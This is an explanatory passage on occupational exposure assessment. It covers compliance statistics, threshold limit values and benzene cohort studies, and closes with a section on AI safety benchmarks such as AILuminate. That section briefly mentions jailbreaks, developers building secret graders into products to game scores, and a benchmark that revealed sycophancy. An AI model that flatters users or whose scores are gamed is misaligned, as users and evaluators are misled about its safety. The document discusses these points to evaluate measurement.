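For the better of the two imaginary workplaces, $U = \log 4 / \log 2 = 2.00$. If a hygienist knew the distribution exactly, any value above 1.645 would be enough, because fewer than 5% of shifts would then exceed the limit. Ten samples give only an estimate of the distribution, so BOHS requires 2.005. Ten samples with a geometric mean of exactly 25 and a GSD of 2 would therefore narrowly fail, although the fitted curve has only 2.3% of shifts above the limit. With eleven samples, the requirement falls to 1.981 and the same figures would pass. The workplace with a GSD of 3 has a $U$ of 1.26 and fails by a wide margin.

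The 70% requirement is a compromise. A stricter one would fail more acceptable workplaces or force employers to take many more samples, while a looser one would pass more unacceptable workplaces. The rule about single results is harder to justify statistically, because even the better workplace has a 19% chance of at least one result above the limit in nine samples. That rule follows from the law, and BOHS expects sensible inspectors to give more weight to whether the ventilation works and is maintained.

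The check on individuals is needed because a group can comply while one of its members does not. Suppose the better workplace has 20 workers. If the 2.3% of shifts above the limit are spread evenly, each worker exceeds it about once in 44 shifts, but if they all belong to one worker, that worker exceeds it on nearly half of all shifts. The law does not allow an employer to offset one worker's high exposure against another's low exposure, and a low group average does not protect the lungs of the worker with high exposure.

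A pass also holds only for a limited time, because ventilation deteriorates and people change how they work, often without anyone noticing. BOHS suggests repeating the measurements every two years if the geometric mean is below a tenth of the limit, and every three months if it is above half the limit.

### How accurate are hygienists' judgements?

Most exposure assessments involve no measurement. A large company may have tens of thousands of combinations of task, workplace and chemical, too many to sample. Hygienists instead judge whether exposure is likely to be a problem from the process, the chemical and the ventilation. Their judgement also determines whether anyone takes samples later.

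Researchers have tested these judgements by asking hygienists whether the 95th percentile of exposure for a task is below 10% of the limit, between 10% and 50%, between 50% and 100%, or above the limit. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Vadali, Ramachandran and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Training on Exposure Judgment Accuracy of Industrial Hygienists*, recruited 49 hygienists from six companies to assess 22 tasks at their own firms. The hygienists first judged each task from a description, then saw the measurements one at a time and could revise their answer after each.

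Before seeing measurements, the hygienists were right 35% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. With measurements, they were right 46% of the time. After the researchers taught them simple rules for estimating the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution, their accuracy rose to 69%. Vadali and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier study by Logan and colleagues (2009), in which 75 hygienists watched videos of industrial tasks and saw measurements. Training raised their accuracy from 43% to 63%.

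In the 2012 experiment, 18 of the 22 tasks belonged in the top exposure category, so always answering "above the limit" would have been right for about 82% of them. Hygienists could hardly overestimate exposures that were already in the top category, so their many underestimates are weak evidence of a general bias. They also judged the same tasks before and after the training, so part of the improvement could have come from having already seen the measurements.

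Another part of the experiment avoids some of these problems. The hygienists took a test with small invented sets of measurements before the training and a different test afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 48% to 67%, and the share of underestimates fell from 39% to 14%. Vadali and colleagues suspect that many hygienists had been picturing a symmetrical bell curve, which has far fewer very high values than a lognormal distribution. In a separate analysis of the same hygienists, *Effect of Training, Education, Professional Experience, and Need for Cognition* (Vadali, Ramachandran and Banerjee, 2012) found that years of experience and professional certification also predicted accuracy.

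Simple rules can help hygienists judge exposure more accurately, even without measurements. Arnold, Stenzel and colleagues (2016), in *Using checklists and algorithms to improve qualitative exposure judgment accuracy*, tested a checklist on 39 practising hygienists and 8 students. One of its rules for vapours is to take the highest concentration the air could hold and divide it by ten for each step up in ventilation or containment. Judgements were right 33% of the time without the checklist and 63% with it. The experiment used only 11 workplace scenarios, so the size of the improvement may not hold across industry.

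Hygienists seem to be better at ranking tasks by exposure than at judging whether a task's exposure exceeds a limit. Vadali and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of 97 tasks in which ratings on a four-point scale correlated significantly with measured average exposure. A ranking helps a hygienist decide where to sample first, but it cannot show whether even the highest-ranked task is safe.

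Sampling solves this problem only if hygienists interpret the samples properly. In *Filling the Gaps*, Rutkowski interviewed two people who helped design a 2023 survey of practitioners for the American Industrial Hygiene Association. Fewer than a third of respondents routinely used statistics, and only a third systematically defined similar exposure groups for all workers and airborne chemicals. Six percent judged exposure unacceptable only when the average was above the limit. By that standard, the workplace with a GSD of 3 would pass easily even though its workers exceeded the limit on one shift in ten.

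Many respondents said that they had too few measurements for statistics. Mulhausen (2024), in *One Is the Loneliest Number*, calls this excuse "nonsensical". From a single result of 20 ppm against a limit of 100 ppm, Mulhausen calculates a 38.7% chance that the 95th percentile is above the limit. The calculation assumes a spread based on other workplaces, because one sample contains no information about variation. It gives good reason to take a second sample, but it is a poor basis for declaring a workplace safe.

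### Where the limits come from

An exposure measurement, whether 20 ppm of a gas or forty minutes a day with a chatbot, is hard to interpret until someone has decided how much is too much. In industry, those decisions have changed a great deal over time. The recommended limit for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, fell from 500 ppm in 1945 to 5 ppm by 1988, so an exposure of 50 ppm went from a tenth of the limit to ten times the limit.

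*The Global Landscape of Occupational Exposure Limits* (Deveau, Chen and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea of such limits to Germany in the 1880s, where two researchers used animal experiments to look for safe levels of carbon monoxide, ammonia and hydrogen chloride. The most influential list began in the 1940s, when the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a professional association, published what it now calls threshold limit values. The list grew from 63 substances to more than 500 by the early 1990s (Galer, 1992). The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) turned the 1968 list into law, and West Germany, Britain, Japan and Sweden drew on ACGIH's values for their own lists.

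In ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction*, a threshold limit value represents conditions under which "nearly all workers" may be exposed every day over a working lifetime without harm to their health. ACGIH publishes a summary of the evidence for each value. Its committee gave most weight to studies of people and used animal experiments mainly where human evidence was missing.

### The dispute over threshold limit values

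Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, reviewed the human studies that ACGIH cited. The 1976 edition of ACGIH's evidence contained 225 limits that relied at least partly on human experience. Roach and Rappaport collected about 80% of the published references and kept those that reported both the concentration and the number of people affected. This left 158 data sets on 70 substances. The groups were mostly small, with a median of about ten people.

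Among people who breathed concentrations at or below the limit, 17% had the kind of effect that the limit was meant to prevent. For irritants, the figure was 93 out of 174. Everyone had symptoms in eight of the groups at or below the limit, and only eleven groups had no symptoms at all. The limit for butyl alcohol, for example, was 50 ppm, but all ten volunteers in the cited experiment felt pronounced throat irritation at that concentration. The study cited for chlorine dioxide found slight bronchitis in 7 of 12 workers exposed to concentrations below the limit. The results for the 1986 edition were similar, with 14% affected.

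In the 1976 data, a group's exposure relative to the limit explained almost none of the variation in how many people were affected ($r^2 = 0.005$). The limits were more closely related to the concentrations the studies had found in workplaces ($r^2 = 0.26$, and 0.61 in the 1986 data). A typical limit was within a factor of two of the average exposure in the cited studies. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had mostly set the limits at levels industry was already achieving.

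The 17% isn't an estimate of the share of workers harmed across industry, because a single group of 1,182 workers makes up more than two-fifths of the total. Without that group, the share would be 27%. Roach and Rappaport also had $p(d)$ but not $p(0)$, the rate among unexposed people. For example, six of 47 workers who breathed benzene below the limit had low haemoglobin, but so do some people with no exposure to benzene. The missing rate matters little for volunteers whose throats began to sting in a test chamber, but much more for slow changes in the blood or nerves.

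Limits and prevailing exposures could be correlated even if the committee thinks only about health, because employers may keep more toxic substances at lower concentrations and the committee may set lower limits for them. The studies ACGIH cited are harder to explain away. Roach and Rappaport compared ACGIH's statements with the original papers for 28 substances and found that the papers had reported harm below the limit for 21 of them.

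Defenders of the limits had answered earlier criticism in 1988. Herbert Stokinger, a former chairman of the committee, wrote that in more than 40 years there had been "no instance of serious health effects" when exposures stayed at or below the limits. Ernest Mastromatteo, the chairman at the time, maintained that the limits were health recommendations, though they might not protect some unusually susceptible workers. A stinging throat is not a serious health effect, so much of the 1990 evidence on irritants is compatible with Stokinger's claim. But one of the cited studies had found abnormally dense bone in 48 of 189 workers exposed to fluorides, whose average exposure was below the limit. Roach and Rappaport accepted that this might be only an early warning of disease. They also noted that all the published surveys behind the limits covered fewer than 10,000 employees, which is too few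 to support a claim that serious harm never happened.

In a 1968 paper, Stokinger also argued for relying on industrial experience because it produced "realistic" limits and avoided large safety factors that would lead to "wasteful over-engineering". This is a reasonable argument about cost, which belongs to risk management in the 1983 scheme, but ACGIH presented the resulting limits as risk assessment.

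Companies also had some influence on the limits through unpublished communications that outsiders could not check. *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) found that these communications had been important in setting limits for 104 substances and were the only documented basis for 15 of them.

The limits are still useful despite these problems. Galer called them a valuable tool and included exposure reduction among the measures credited with a substantial fall in occupational illness. A limit that only reflects what the better factories achieve can still force the worse ones to improve. Roach and Rappaport themselves advised hygienists to keep average exposure between a quarter and a tenth of the limit, using it as a reference point but not relying on it as a threshold.

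ACGIH now gives the year in which it last substantially reviewed the evidence for each value. OSHA tried to adopt ACGIH's newer list in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck the change down in 1992. Many legal limits in the United States are still decades old, and OSHA acknowledges that many may be outdated. In the 2023 survey, 48% of hygienists said they used the lowest limit available, whether or not it was the legal one.

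Deveau and colleagues want the organisations that set limits to use more consistent methods and to be open about where feasibility has influenced a limit. Germany did this by keeping one list based on health effects and another based on what technology could achieve. Coverage is a bigger problem. Eighteen organisations together had limits for 1,341 substances, but only 25 had a limit from all eighteen. About 84,000 chemicals are in commerce in the United States, so for most of them a hygienist can measure exposure but has no official limit to compare it with.

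## Worker health records: linking past exposure to disease

To set a limit from human evidence, researchers need to know how much of a substance people took in and what happened to them afterwards. For diseases that take years to develop, the usual method is an occupational cohort study. Epidemiologists list everyone who worked in a particular place between two dates, including those who stayed healthy. They estimate each worker's past exposure, trace who has died and from what, and compare the number of deaths with the number expected.

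Few workers in the 1940s wore samplers, so exposure estimates come from job histories and whatever old measurements survive. Researchers build a job-exposure matrix, a table with a row for each job, a column for each year and an estimated concentration in each cell. A worker who spent five years in a job at 10 ppm and three years in a job at 20 ppm has a cumulative exposure of 5 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 110 ppm-years.

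For the expected deaths, researchers count person-years, one for each year that a worker is alive and under observation. They sort the person-years by age, sex and calendar period, and multiply each total by the death rate of similar people in the general population. Dividing the observed deaths by the expected deaths gives the standardised mortality ratio (SMR):

$$\text{SMR} = \frac{\text{observed deaths}}{\sum_i n_i r_i}$$

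Here $n_i$ is the number of person-years in group $i$ and $r_i$ is the population's death rate in that group. The expected deaths stand in for $p(0)$, the risk without exposure. Roach and Rappaport lacked that risk when they reviewed the evidence behind occupational limits.

### Benzene: fifty years of case reports

Benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, damages the bone marrow, where blood cells form. The review *Leukemia and Benzene* reports that workers' blood counts can fall within months of first exposure, but leukaemia, a cancer of the blood-forming cells, may take years to appear, which made the link harder to establish. French doctors described a case in 1928. Ten years later, two doctors in Turin reported 60 cases of aplastic anaemia (failure of the bone marrow) and 10 of leukaemia among workers who used benzene. In 1974, doctors in Istanbul described leukaemia in shoemakers,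 whose trade had switched to a benzene-based glue.

Most of these reports omitted how many people had worked with benzene and for how long. Without those figures, ten leukaemia cases could be far more than expected or about the expected number.

Animal experiments were little help for decades. In 1979, 51 years after the French case, researchers in Bologna published what they called the first experimental demonstration that benzene causes cancer. Rats and mice then developed tumours in many organs, but EPA's *Carcinogenic Effects of Benzene* (1998) still found no reproducible animal model of the leukaemia that benzene causes in people. The risk estimate that the EPA derived from workers in 1985 was also about ten times the estimate from three animal inhalation studies.

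### The Supreme Court asks how large the risk is

In 1974 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) advised that the possibility of leukaemia from benzene "cannot be dismissed". By 1976 NIOSH had better evidence and recommended a limit of 1 ppm. OSHA cut the legal limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm in 1978. It had strong evidence that benzene causes leukaemia, but it did not estimate how many workers would get it at 10 ppm. It assumed no level of a carcinogen is safe and chose the lowest level it thought feasible. In the terms of the 1983 scheme, OSHA went from hazard identification to risk management without a dose-response assessment.

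The oil industry's trade association sued and won in a federal appeals court, and the Supreme Court upheld that result five to four in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). No opinion had a majority, but the leading one held that before OSHA tightens a limit, it must find that workers face a significant risk under the existing one. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, the opinion said, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. OSHA did not need scientific certainty to make this finding and could use cautious assumptions.

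According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case, Justice Powell would also have required a rule's costs to bear a reasonable relation to its benefits. The four dissenters objected that the ruling made workers carry the burden of medical uncertainty. That objection is serious because a risk to people usually can't be measured until many of them have been exposed to it. But thousands of workers had already breathed benzene for years, and NIOSH was following some of them.

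### The rubber-film workers

Three plants in St. Marys and Akron, Ohio, made a thin film sold as Pliofilm from the late 1930s until 1976. Workers dissolved natural rubber in benzene, spread the solution on a conveyor and let the benzene evaporate. Little else in the process was likely to harm the blood, so these workers' health records are better evidence on benzene than those of painters or printers, who breathe many solvents.

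Rinsky, Hornung and colleagues (2002), in *Benzene Exposure and Hematopoietic Mortality*, followed 1,291 exposed workers to the end of 1996. By then 679 had died, against 695 expected. Deaths from all causes therefore gave no sign of a problem. Deaths from leukaemia did, and the excess grew with exposure. These are the figures for the 1,165 white men, who had all of the leukaemia deaths among the exposed workers:

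| Cumulative exposure (ppm-years) | Leukaemia deaths observed | Expected | SMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 6 | 4.13 | 1.5 |
| 40 to 200 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.2 |
| 200 to 400 | 2 | 0.36 | 5.6 |
| Above 400 | 3 | 0.13 | 24 |
| All | 15 | 5.87 | 2.6 |

The death counts in each row are very small. Chance could easily explain six deaths where about four were expected, and the 95% confidence interval for the SMR above 400 ppm-years runs from 4.8 to 79. The steady rise across the four rows is more convincing than any single row.

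Longer follow-up changed the estimates a good deal. In 1985, NIOSH sent OSHA an earlier analysis of the same workforce, *NIOSH Testimony on Benzene and Leukemia* (Millar, 1985), with only nine leukaemia deaths. Its exponential curve implied that 40 years at 10 ppm would multiply the risk by 221, with a confidence interval from 4.8 to 9,897. By 2002 a straight line fitted the data slightly better:

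$$\text{relative risk} = 1 + 0.0233x$$

Here $x$ is cumulative exposure in ppm-years. For 40 years at 10 ppm, the old legal limit, this gives a relative risk of about 10, where the earlier curve gave 221. For 40 years at 1 ppm, the new limit, it gives 1.9 instead of 1.7.

OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) restored the 1 ppm limit, with a short-term limit of 5 ppm, and this time the rule stayed in force. According to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), OSHA still expected 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm, ten times the risk the Court had given as an example of one that might be significant, but did not consider a lower limit feasible. In the nine years between the two rules, an estimated 9,600 American workers were exposed to between 1 and 10 ppm of benzene and another 370 to more than 10 ppm, according to *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay*. The workplace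 limit was still 1 ppm in 2023, when Public Health Watch published *The science on benzene keeps getting scarier. Industry remains in denial*.

### The healthy worker effect

Researchers usually calculate the expected deaths in a cohort study from death rates in the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job. Workers therefore tend to die at lower rates than the general population, even when their work harms them.

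Suppose 1,000 people in a town of 10,000 adults are too ill to work, and 5% of them die each year, compared with 0.5% of the other 9,000. The town has 95 deaths a year, a rate of 0.95%. A factory hires 1,000 of the healthy people. Without any hazard, five of them would die each year. A chemical in the factory kills two more, so seven die. At the town's rate, 9.5 deaths would be expected. Dividing seven by 9.5 gives a standardized mortality ratio (SMR) of 0.74. The chemical has raised the workers' death rate by 40%, but the factory looks safer than the town.

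The effect is usually weaker for diseases such as leukaemia, which few people have when they apply for a job, and it fades as a workforce ages. Researchers can reduce it by comparing workers with other workers. When Rinsky and colleagues fitted their line, they compared exposed workers with 554 employees of the same departments who had no benzene exposure. A related bias can still remain. If workers who feel unwell leave early, those with the longest exposure will be unusually tough, and a harmful dose will seem less harmful than it is.

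### Three reconstructions of past exposure

The cohort's death certificates are fairly reliable, but its exposure figures are much less so. According to the EPA, the plants have no air measurements from the years before 1946, when exposure was probably highest, and only four from 1946 itself.

For the NIOSH analysis, a statistics intern who did not know which workers had died of leukaemia sorted the job titles into exposure classes and wrote the rules for filling gaps. The intern interpolated between earlier and later measurements, used the oldest ones for the years before them, and applied figures from St. Marys to the Akron plants, which had few measurements. The team thought the exposure estimates were more likely to be too high than too low on average, because hygienists had mostly sampled trouble spots. But the surveys had probably missed spills, and the estimates left out absorption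 through the skin.

Kenny Crump and Bruce Allen made a second set of estimates for OSHA in 1984. They assumed that exposure had fallen in proportion to the recommended limit, which dropped from 100 ppm in 1941 to 10 ppm in 1969. If the measured exposure in a job was 5 ppm when the limit was 10, they would assume it had been 50 ppm when the limit was 100.

Paustenbach, Price and colleagues (1992) produced a third set of exposure estimates, generally the highest, in *Reevaluation of benzene exposure for the Pliofilm (rubberworker) cohort*. They allowed for skin contact, long wartime working weeks and instruments they believed had read too low.

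Utterback and Rinsky (1995), in *Benzene Exposure Assessment in Rubber Hydrochloride Workers*, criticized the third set in detail. For one job, that set counted skin contact as equivalent to breathing an extra 73 ppm. The figure was based on benzene covering the skin from fingertips to elbows and on an absorption rate that the original experimenters had called a maximum. With contact limited to the hands and a lower rate, Utterback and Rinsky calculated 2.5 ppm. They also argued that the reconstructed exposures, which averaged above 250 ppm for one job, would have caused an epidemic of fatal aplastic anaemia, whereas the cohort had a single death from it, in 1966.

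The argument about anaemia is strong but not conclusive. The cohort study includes only deaths from 1950 onward, and Utterback and Rinsky mention a rubber worker, reportedly from the film plant, who had died of aplastic anaemia by 1942. Rinsky was also defending his own estimates. Some 17,000 old blood counts from 459 of the workers might have resolved the question. The counts rose until about 1948, which suggests that exposure was falling, but the EPA concluded that they could not be used to determine how high it had been before. Counts taken before people joined the rubber-film department rose in a similar way, so falling benzene exposure may not fully explain the rise.

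For the same number of deaths, a higher estimate of past exposure generally means a lower estimated risk per ppm. The EPA compared the three sets of estimates using one statistical model. The last column of the table below converts the EPA's relative risks into extra deaths, assuming that 9 in 1,000 workers would die of leukaemia anyway, the rate implied by the 2002 study's expected deaths.

| Exposure estimates | Relative risk at 45 ppm-years | Relative risk at 450 ppm-years | Extra deaths per 1,000 workers at 45 ppm-years |
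|---|---|---|---|
| Rinsky | 1.19 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Crump and Allen | 1.04 | 1.43 | 0.4 |
| Paustenbach | 1.07 | 1.96 | 0.6 |

An exposure of 45 ppm-years is a 45-year working life at 1 ppm. The Court's figure of one in a thousand lies between the estimate in the first row and those in the other two, so the choice of exposure history could decide whether the remaining risk at today's limit looks significant. Paxton, Chinchilli and colleagues (1994), in *Leukemia risk associated with benzene exposure in the Pliofilm cohort*, preferred the lower figures and put the best estimate at 0.3 to 0.5 extra deaths per 1,000. The choice of dose-response curve matters at least as much. The 2002 straight-line model gives a relative risk of 2.05 at the same exposure, or about 9 extra deaths per 1,000.

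All these estimates assume that cumulative exposure is the right measure of dose, so that one year at 40 ppm counts the same as 40 years at 1 ppm. The EPA describes a study of 91 leukaemia cases among petroleum workers that casts some doubt on this assumption. For one group of leukaemias, risk was related to short peaks of exposure but not to the cumulative total.

### Random error in exposure estimates

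The three histories differ systematically. Random error, by contrast, makes exposure estimates too high for some workers and too low for others, which usually makes the dose-response relationship look flatter than it is.

Suppose 1,000 workers had a high dose, which gives 3% of them a disease, and 1,000 had a low dose, which gives it to 1%. The true risk ratio is 3. The records put a random 20% of each group in the wrong category. The "high" group then contains 800 high-dose workers with 24 cases and 200 low-dose workers with 2, a rate of 2.6%. The "low" group contains 800 low-dose workers with 8 cases and 200 high-dose workers with 6, a rate of 1.4%. The ratio falls to 1.9, and the apparent benefit of moving from the high dose to the low one falls from 2 percentage points to 1.2. A study that relied on people's guesses about their chatbot use would have the same problem.

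One exception arises when researchers give everyone in a job the correct average exposure for that job. Individual workers still differ from the average, often by a lot, as Kromhout and colleagues found, but this error leaves the slope of a straight-line relationship roughly correct and mainly makes the estimate less precise. Another exception is error that depends on who fell ill. It can bias the result in either direction, so it mattered that the intern did not know which workers had fallen ill.

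Researchers in China followed 74,828 benzene workers at 672 factories. *A brief review of relationship between occupational benzene exposure and hematopoietic cancer* gives the relative risk of one group of leukaemias as 2.0 at average exposures below 10 ppm, 5.8 between 10 and 24 ppm, and only 2.6 above that. The risk may be lower at the highest exposures because the body converts benzene into its toxic products less efficiently at high concentrations. But the drop may also be due to error, since only 38% of the exposure estimates came from measurements (3% for the earliest years) and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

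### Vinyl chloride and asbestos

Regulators acted on vinyl chloride far more quickly than on benzene. Around 1970 the Italian doctor Pierluigi Viola reported tumours in rats that had breathed it at 30,000 ppm, when the American limit was 500 ppm. Cesare Maltoni, working in Bologna for European manufacturers, then found angiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, in the livers of rats exposed to 250 ppm. The companies kept his results confidential during 1973. In January 1974 B.F. Goodrich disclosed that three workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of the same cancer. OSHA imposed an emergency limit of 50 ppm that April, and a permanent limit of 1 ppm took effect a year later.

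A plant doctor could notice the angiosarcomas without a cohort study because the cancer was so rare. The United States had only about 25 cases of liver angiosarcoma a year. Among 500 workers followed for ten years, the expected number would be about 0.0006, so three cases could hardly be a coincidence. At the rate expected in the rubber-film cohort, the same 500 workers would have 0.66 leukaemia deaths. Chance alone would produce three or more in about 3% of such factories, so some clusters of this size would be expected in a country with many factories. Detecting an excess of leukaemia therefore required a cohort study.

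Even a well-designed cohort study can miss a disease if it ends too soon. In the rubber-film leukaemia cases, workers died 2 to 51 years after first exposure. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen caused mainly by asbestos, typically appears 30 to 40 years after first exposure and rarely before 15. The annual death rate rises with roughly the third or fourth power of the time since first exposure, so it is about 8 to 16 times as high after 40 years as after 20. A study that followed new asbestos workers for ten years might have found no mesothelioma.

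British asbestos imports peaked in the 1960s and 1970s, and the country completed its ban in 1999. Mesothelioma killed about 150 people there in 1968 and about 2,500 a year in the 2010s. Most of those later deaths came from exposures that nobody could undo by the time the disease appeared. By contrast, Rinsky and colleagues found that the excess risk of leukaemia from benzene fell fairly quickly after exposure stopped, and no one in the cohort they studied died of leukaemia between 1992 and 1996.

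### Human dose-response, after the fact

Cohort studies measure how much disease people develop at the doses they received at work, along with their other exposures, habits and illnesses. Animal experiments cannot do this, and workplace sampling measures only the dose. The EPA therefore bases its estimate of benzene's cancer risk on data from the rubber-film workers, despite gaps in their exposure records.

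Most people, however, breathe far less benzene than those workers did, and cohort studies are poor at detecting small risks. At 0.1 ppm, the limit NIOSH recommends, the 2002 line implies about 10% more leukaemia deaths over a 45-year working life. A study would need about 800 expected leukaemia deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting an excess that small. At the rubber-film cohort's rate, it would have to follow about 170,000 workers for as long as Rinsky and colleagues followed theirs.

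The records must also reach someone who will analyse them. Public Health Watch reports that Shell did not disclose a string of cancer deaths among its workers that could have given an early warning about benzene. Even with full disclosure, the evidence would have come from workers who had already breathed benzene, many of whom had died.

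## Benchmarks: testing AI models on fixed prompts

The benzene cohort gave regulators a dose-response curve only after workers had breathed the solvent for years. A developer can run a benchmark on an AI model before anyone uses it. Because no users take part, the test harms nobody, but it also cannot measure how often people come to harm.

Most safety benchmarks work in roughly the same way. The designers list hazards and write prompts that might lead a model into each one. They collect the model's answers, and a grader labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. The grader is usually another AI model, because people would take too long to read thousands of answers. The result is a failure rate, the share of answers labeled unacceptable.

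### How AILuminate works

MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics, produces AILuminate, a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy, defamation, hate, and advice on health, money, law or elections.

A written standard defines an unacceptable answer in each category. An answer may describe violent crimes, for example, but must not enable, encourage or endorse them. Three contractors supplied 24,000 English prompts, half for practice and half for a secret official test, with 1,000 prompts per category in each half. The prompts represent two kinds of malicious or vulnerable user, neither of them an expert attacker. One asks outright, while the other knows a little about safeguards and might claim to be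 a safety researcher.

The model answers each prompt once, with no follow-up. Several language models then grade the answer together. MLCommons trained some of these graders on answers that human raters had labelled. It keeps the graders' identities secret because a developer could otherwise build the same graders into a product and get a perfect score without making the product perfectly safe.

The failure rate determines the grade:

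| Grade | Share of answers that violate the standard |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference system's share |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference system's share |

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring small models that anyone can download and using the worse of their two scores.

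In mid-2026, MLCommons still listed the safety test as version 1.0, although it also calls the English and French tests together version 1.1. MLCommons had added French in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). A companion test, which was still a draft at version 0.5, uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

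### What an AILuminate grade means

Ghosh and colleagues' list of hazards is a way of classifying hazardous content. They write that it "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". In the terms of the 1983 scheme, AILuminate is a form of hazard identification, so a good grade does not show that the risk to users is low.

Most of the grades are also relative. On the scale published with MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a system could violate the standard in 23% of its answers and still be graded Good, because the reference system violated it in about 15%. Roach and Rappaport made a similar complaint about threshold limit values, which seemed to follow what industry was already achieving. MLCommons, at least, says openly that it calibrates the grades to the best accessible systems and expects the standard to rise as those systems improve.

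Ghosh and colleagues think grader error is probably the largest source of uncertainty in the scores. They designed the graders to miss as few bad answers as possible, so the graders wrongly flag many good ones. Ghosh and colleagues say the effect on grades is substantially reduced because the reference system's score has the same bias. But a shared bias does not cancel out of a ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that the graders catch 95% of bad answers and wrongly flag 3% of good ones. A reference system that truly fails on 2% of prompts would be scored as failing on 4.8%, and a model that truly fails on 1% would be scored as failing on 3.9%. The model fails half as often as the reference system and should be graded Very Good, but its measured ratio is 0.81, so it is graded Good. Random errors in exposure records flatten a dose-response relationship in much the same way.

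False alarms matter even more for the top grade, Excellent. If graders wrongly flag more than 0.1% of good answers and nobody corrects the errors, even a flawless model would probably not earn it. No system had earned an Excellent on either test when MLCommons published its jailbreak results.

For specialised advice, graders check whether the answer includes a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to see a doctor, but not whether the advice is true. An answer that gives the wrong drug dose can therefore pass if it includes a disclaimer, while one that gives the correct dose fails if it doesn't. Disclaimers are presumably much easier to grade consistently than medical accuracy. But a wrong dose may harm someone even if the answer included a disclaimer, and Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark leaves out.

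### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them by keyword and with an AI model, and had 29 experts review those that remained. Only 53% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

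Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics benchmarks that reuse questions from an exam students sit without calculators. The examiners therefore chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a high score on those questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, 48% used a contested definition, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as a typical example. Only 16% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, a reader may take a ranking too seriously. If one model fails 50 prompts out of 1,000 and another fails 60, the difference could easily be due to chance.

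Most of the 445 benchmarks measure abilities such as reasoning or programming, and only about 8% concern alignment, so the percentages may not apply to safety tests. Classifying the papers also required judgement. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed safety benchmarks. They searched machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics venues, along with preprints, for papers with "benchmark" and a safety-related word in the title or abstract. They read the papers in batches until they stopped finding new patterns, after about 160 benchmarks, and continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of problem exist, but it does not produce a random sample, and Yu and colleagues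 call their counts indicative.

They found three main limitations, the first of which is coverage. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) tested only for known risks, with prompts fixed in advance. Another 33 tested for new forms of risks that people already expected. Five covered problems that are familiar elsewhere in machine learning but usually neglected in safety tests, and only two were designed to find something unforeseen. One of those two used a language model to write the test questions and revealed sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

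The second limitation is how benchmarks quantify risk. In 79% of them, the main or only result was a pass-fail rate, which counts a rude remark and a dangerous instruction as one failure each. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Some papers called their failure rates "probabilities" of unsafe behaviour, although the rate depends on which prompts the designers chose.

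The third is validity. Designers turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then turn the answers into a score, and either step can make the score a poor measure of harm. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. Users' exposure to harm may not have halved, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm. The improvement might come entirely from removing mild insults that hardly anyone minded, while the worst abuse remains.

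In 68% of the benchmarks, each test was a single prompt and a single answer. This format suits testing for dangerous instructions much better than testing for emotional dependence on a chatbot. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), a separate project with the same main title, reviewed AI ethics more widely and found a similar neglect of users. Of the 791 measures it collected from 257 papers, about 57% assessed the model, 43% its outputs, and only 25% how users interact with the outputs. Some measures counted in more than one group.

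### The comparison with toxicology

A safety benchmark resembles a test of a chemical's potency at an artificially high dose. Kerns and colleagues gave some rats far more formaldehyde than people normally breathe, so that a few hundred animals would be enough to reveal a cancer. For much the same reason, AILuminate's prompts all come from imagined malicious or vulnerable users. If one message in 1,000 were hazardous, a random sample of 12,000 messages would contain only about 12 hazardous ones.

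Benchmarks have two advantages over the rat experiment. Developers can test the same model that people will use, instead of inferring its behaviour from that of another species. They can also scale the result down to ordinary use more easily. A rat that breathes a tenth of the concentration may have much less than a tenth of the cancer risk, or no added risk. But when each prompt starts a new conversation, a model's answer to a hazardous prompt does not depend on how many other hazardous prompts it receives, so if such prompts become ten times rarer, the failures should too.

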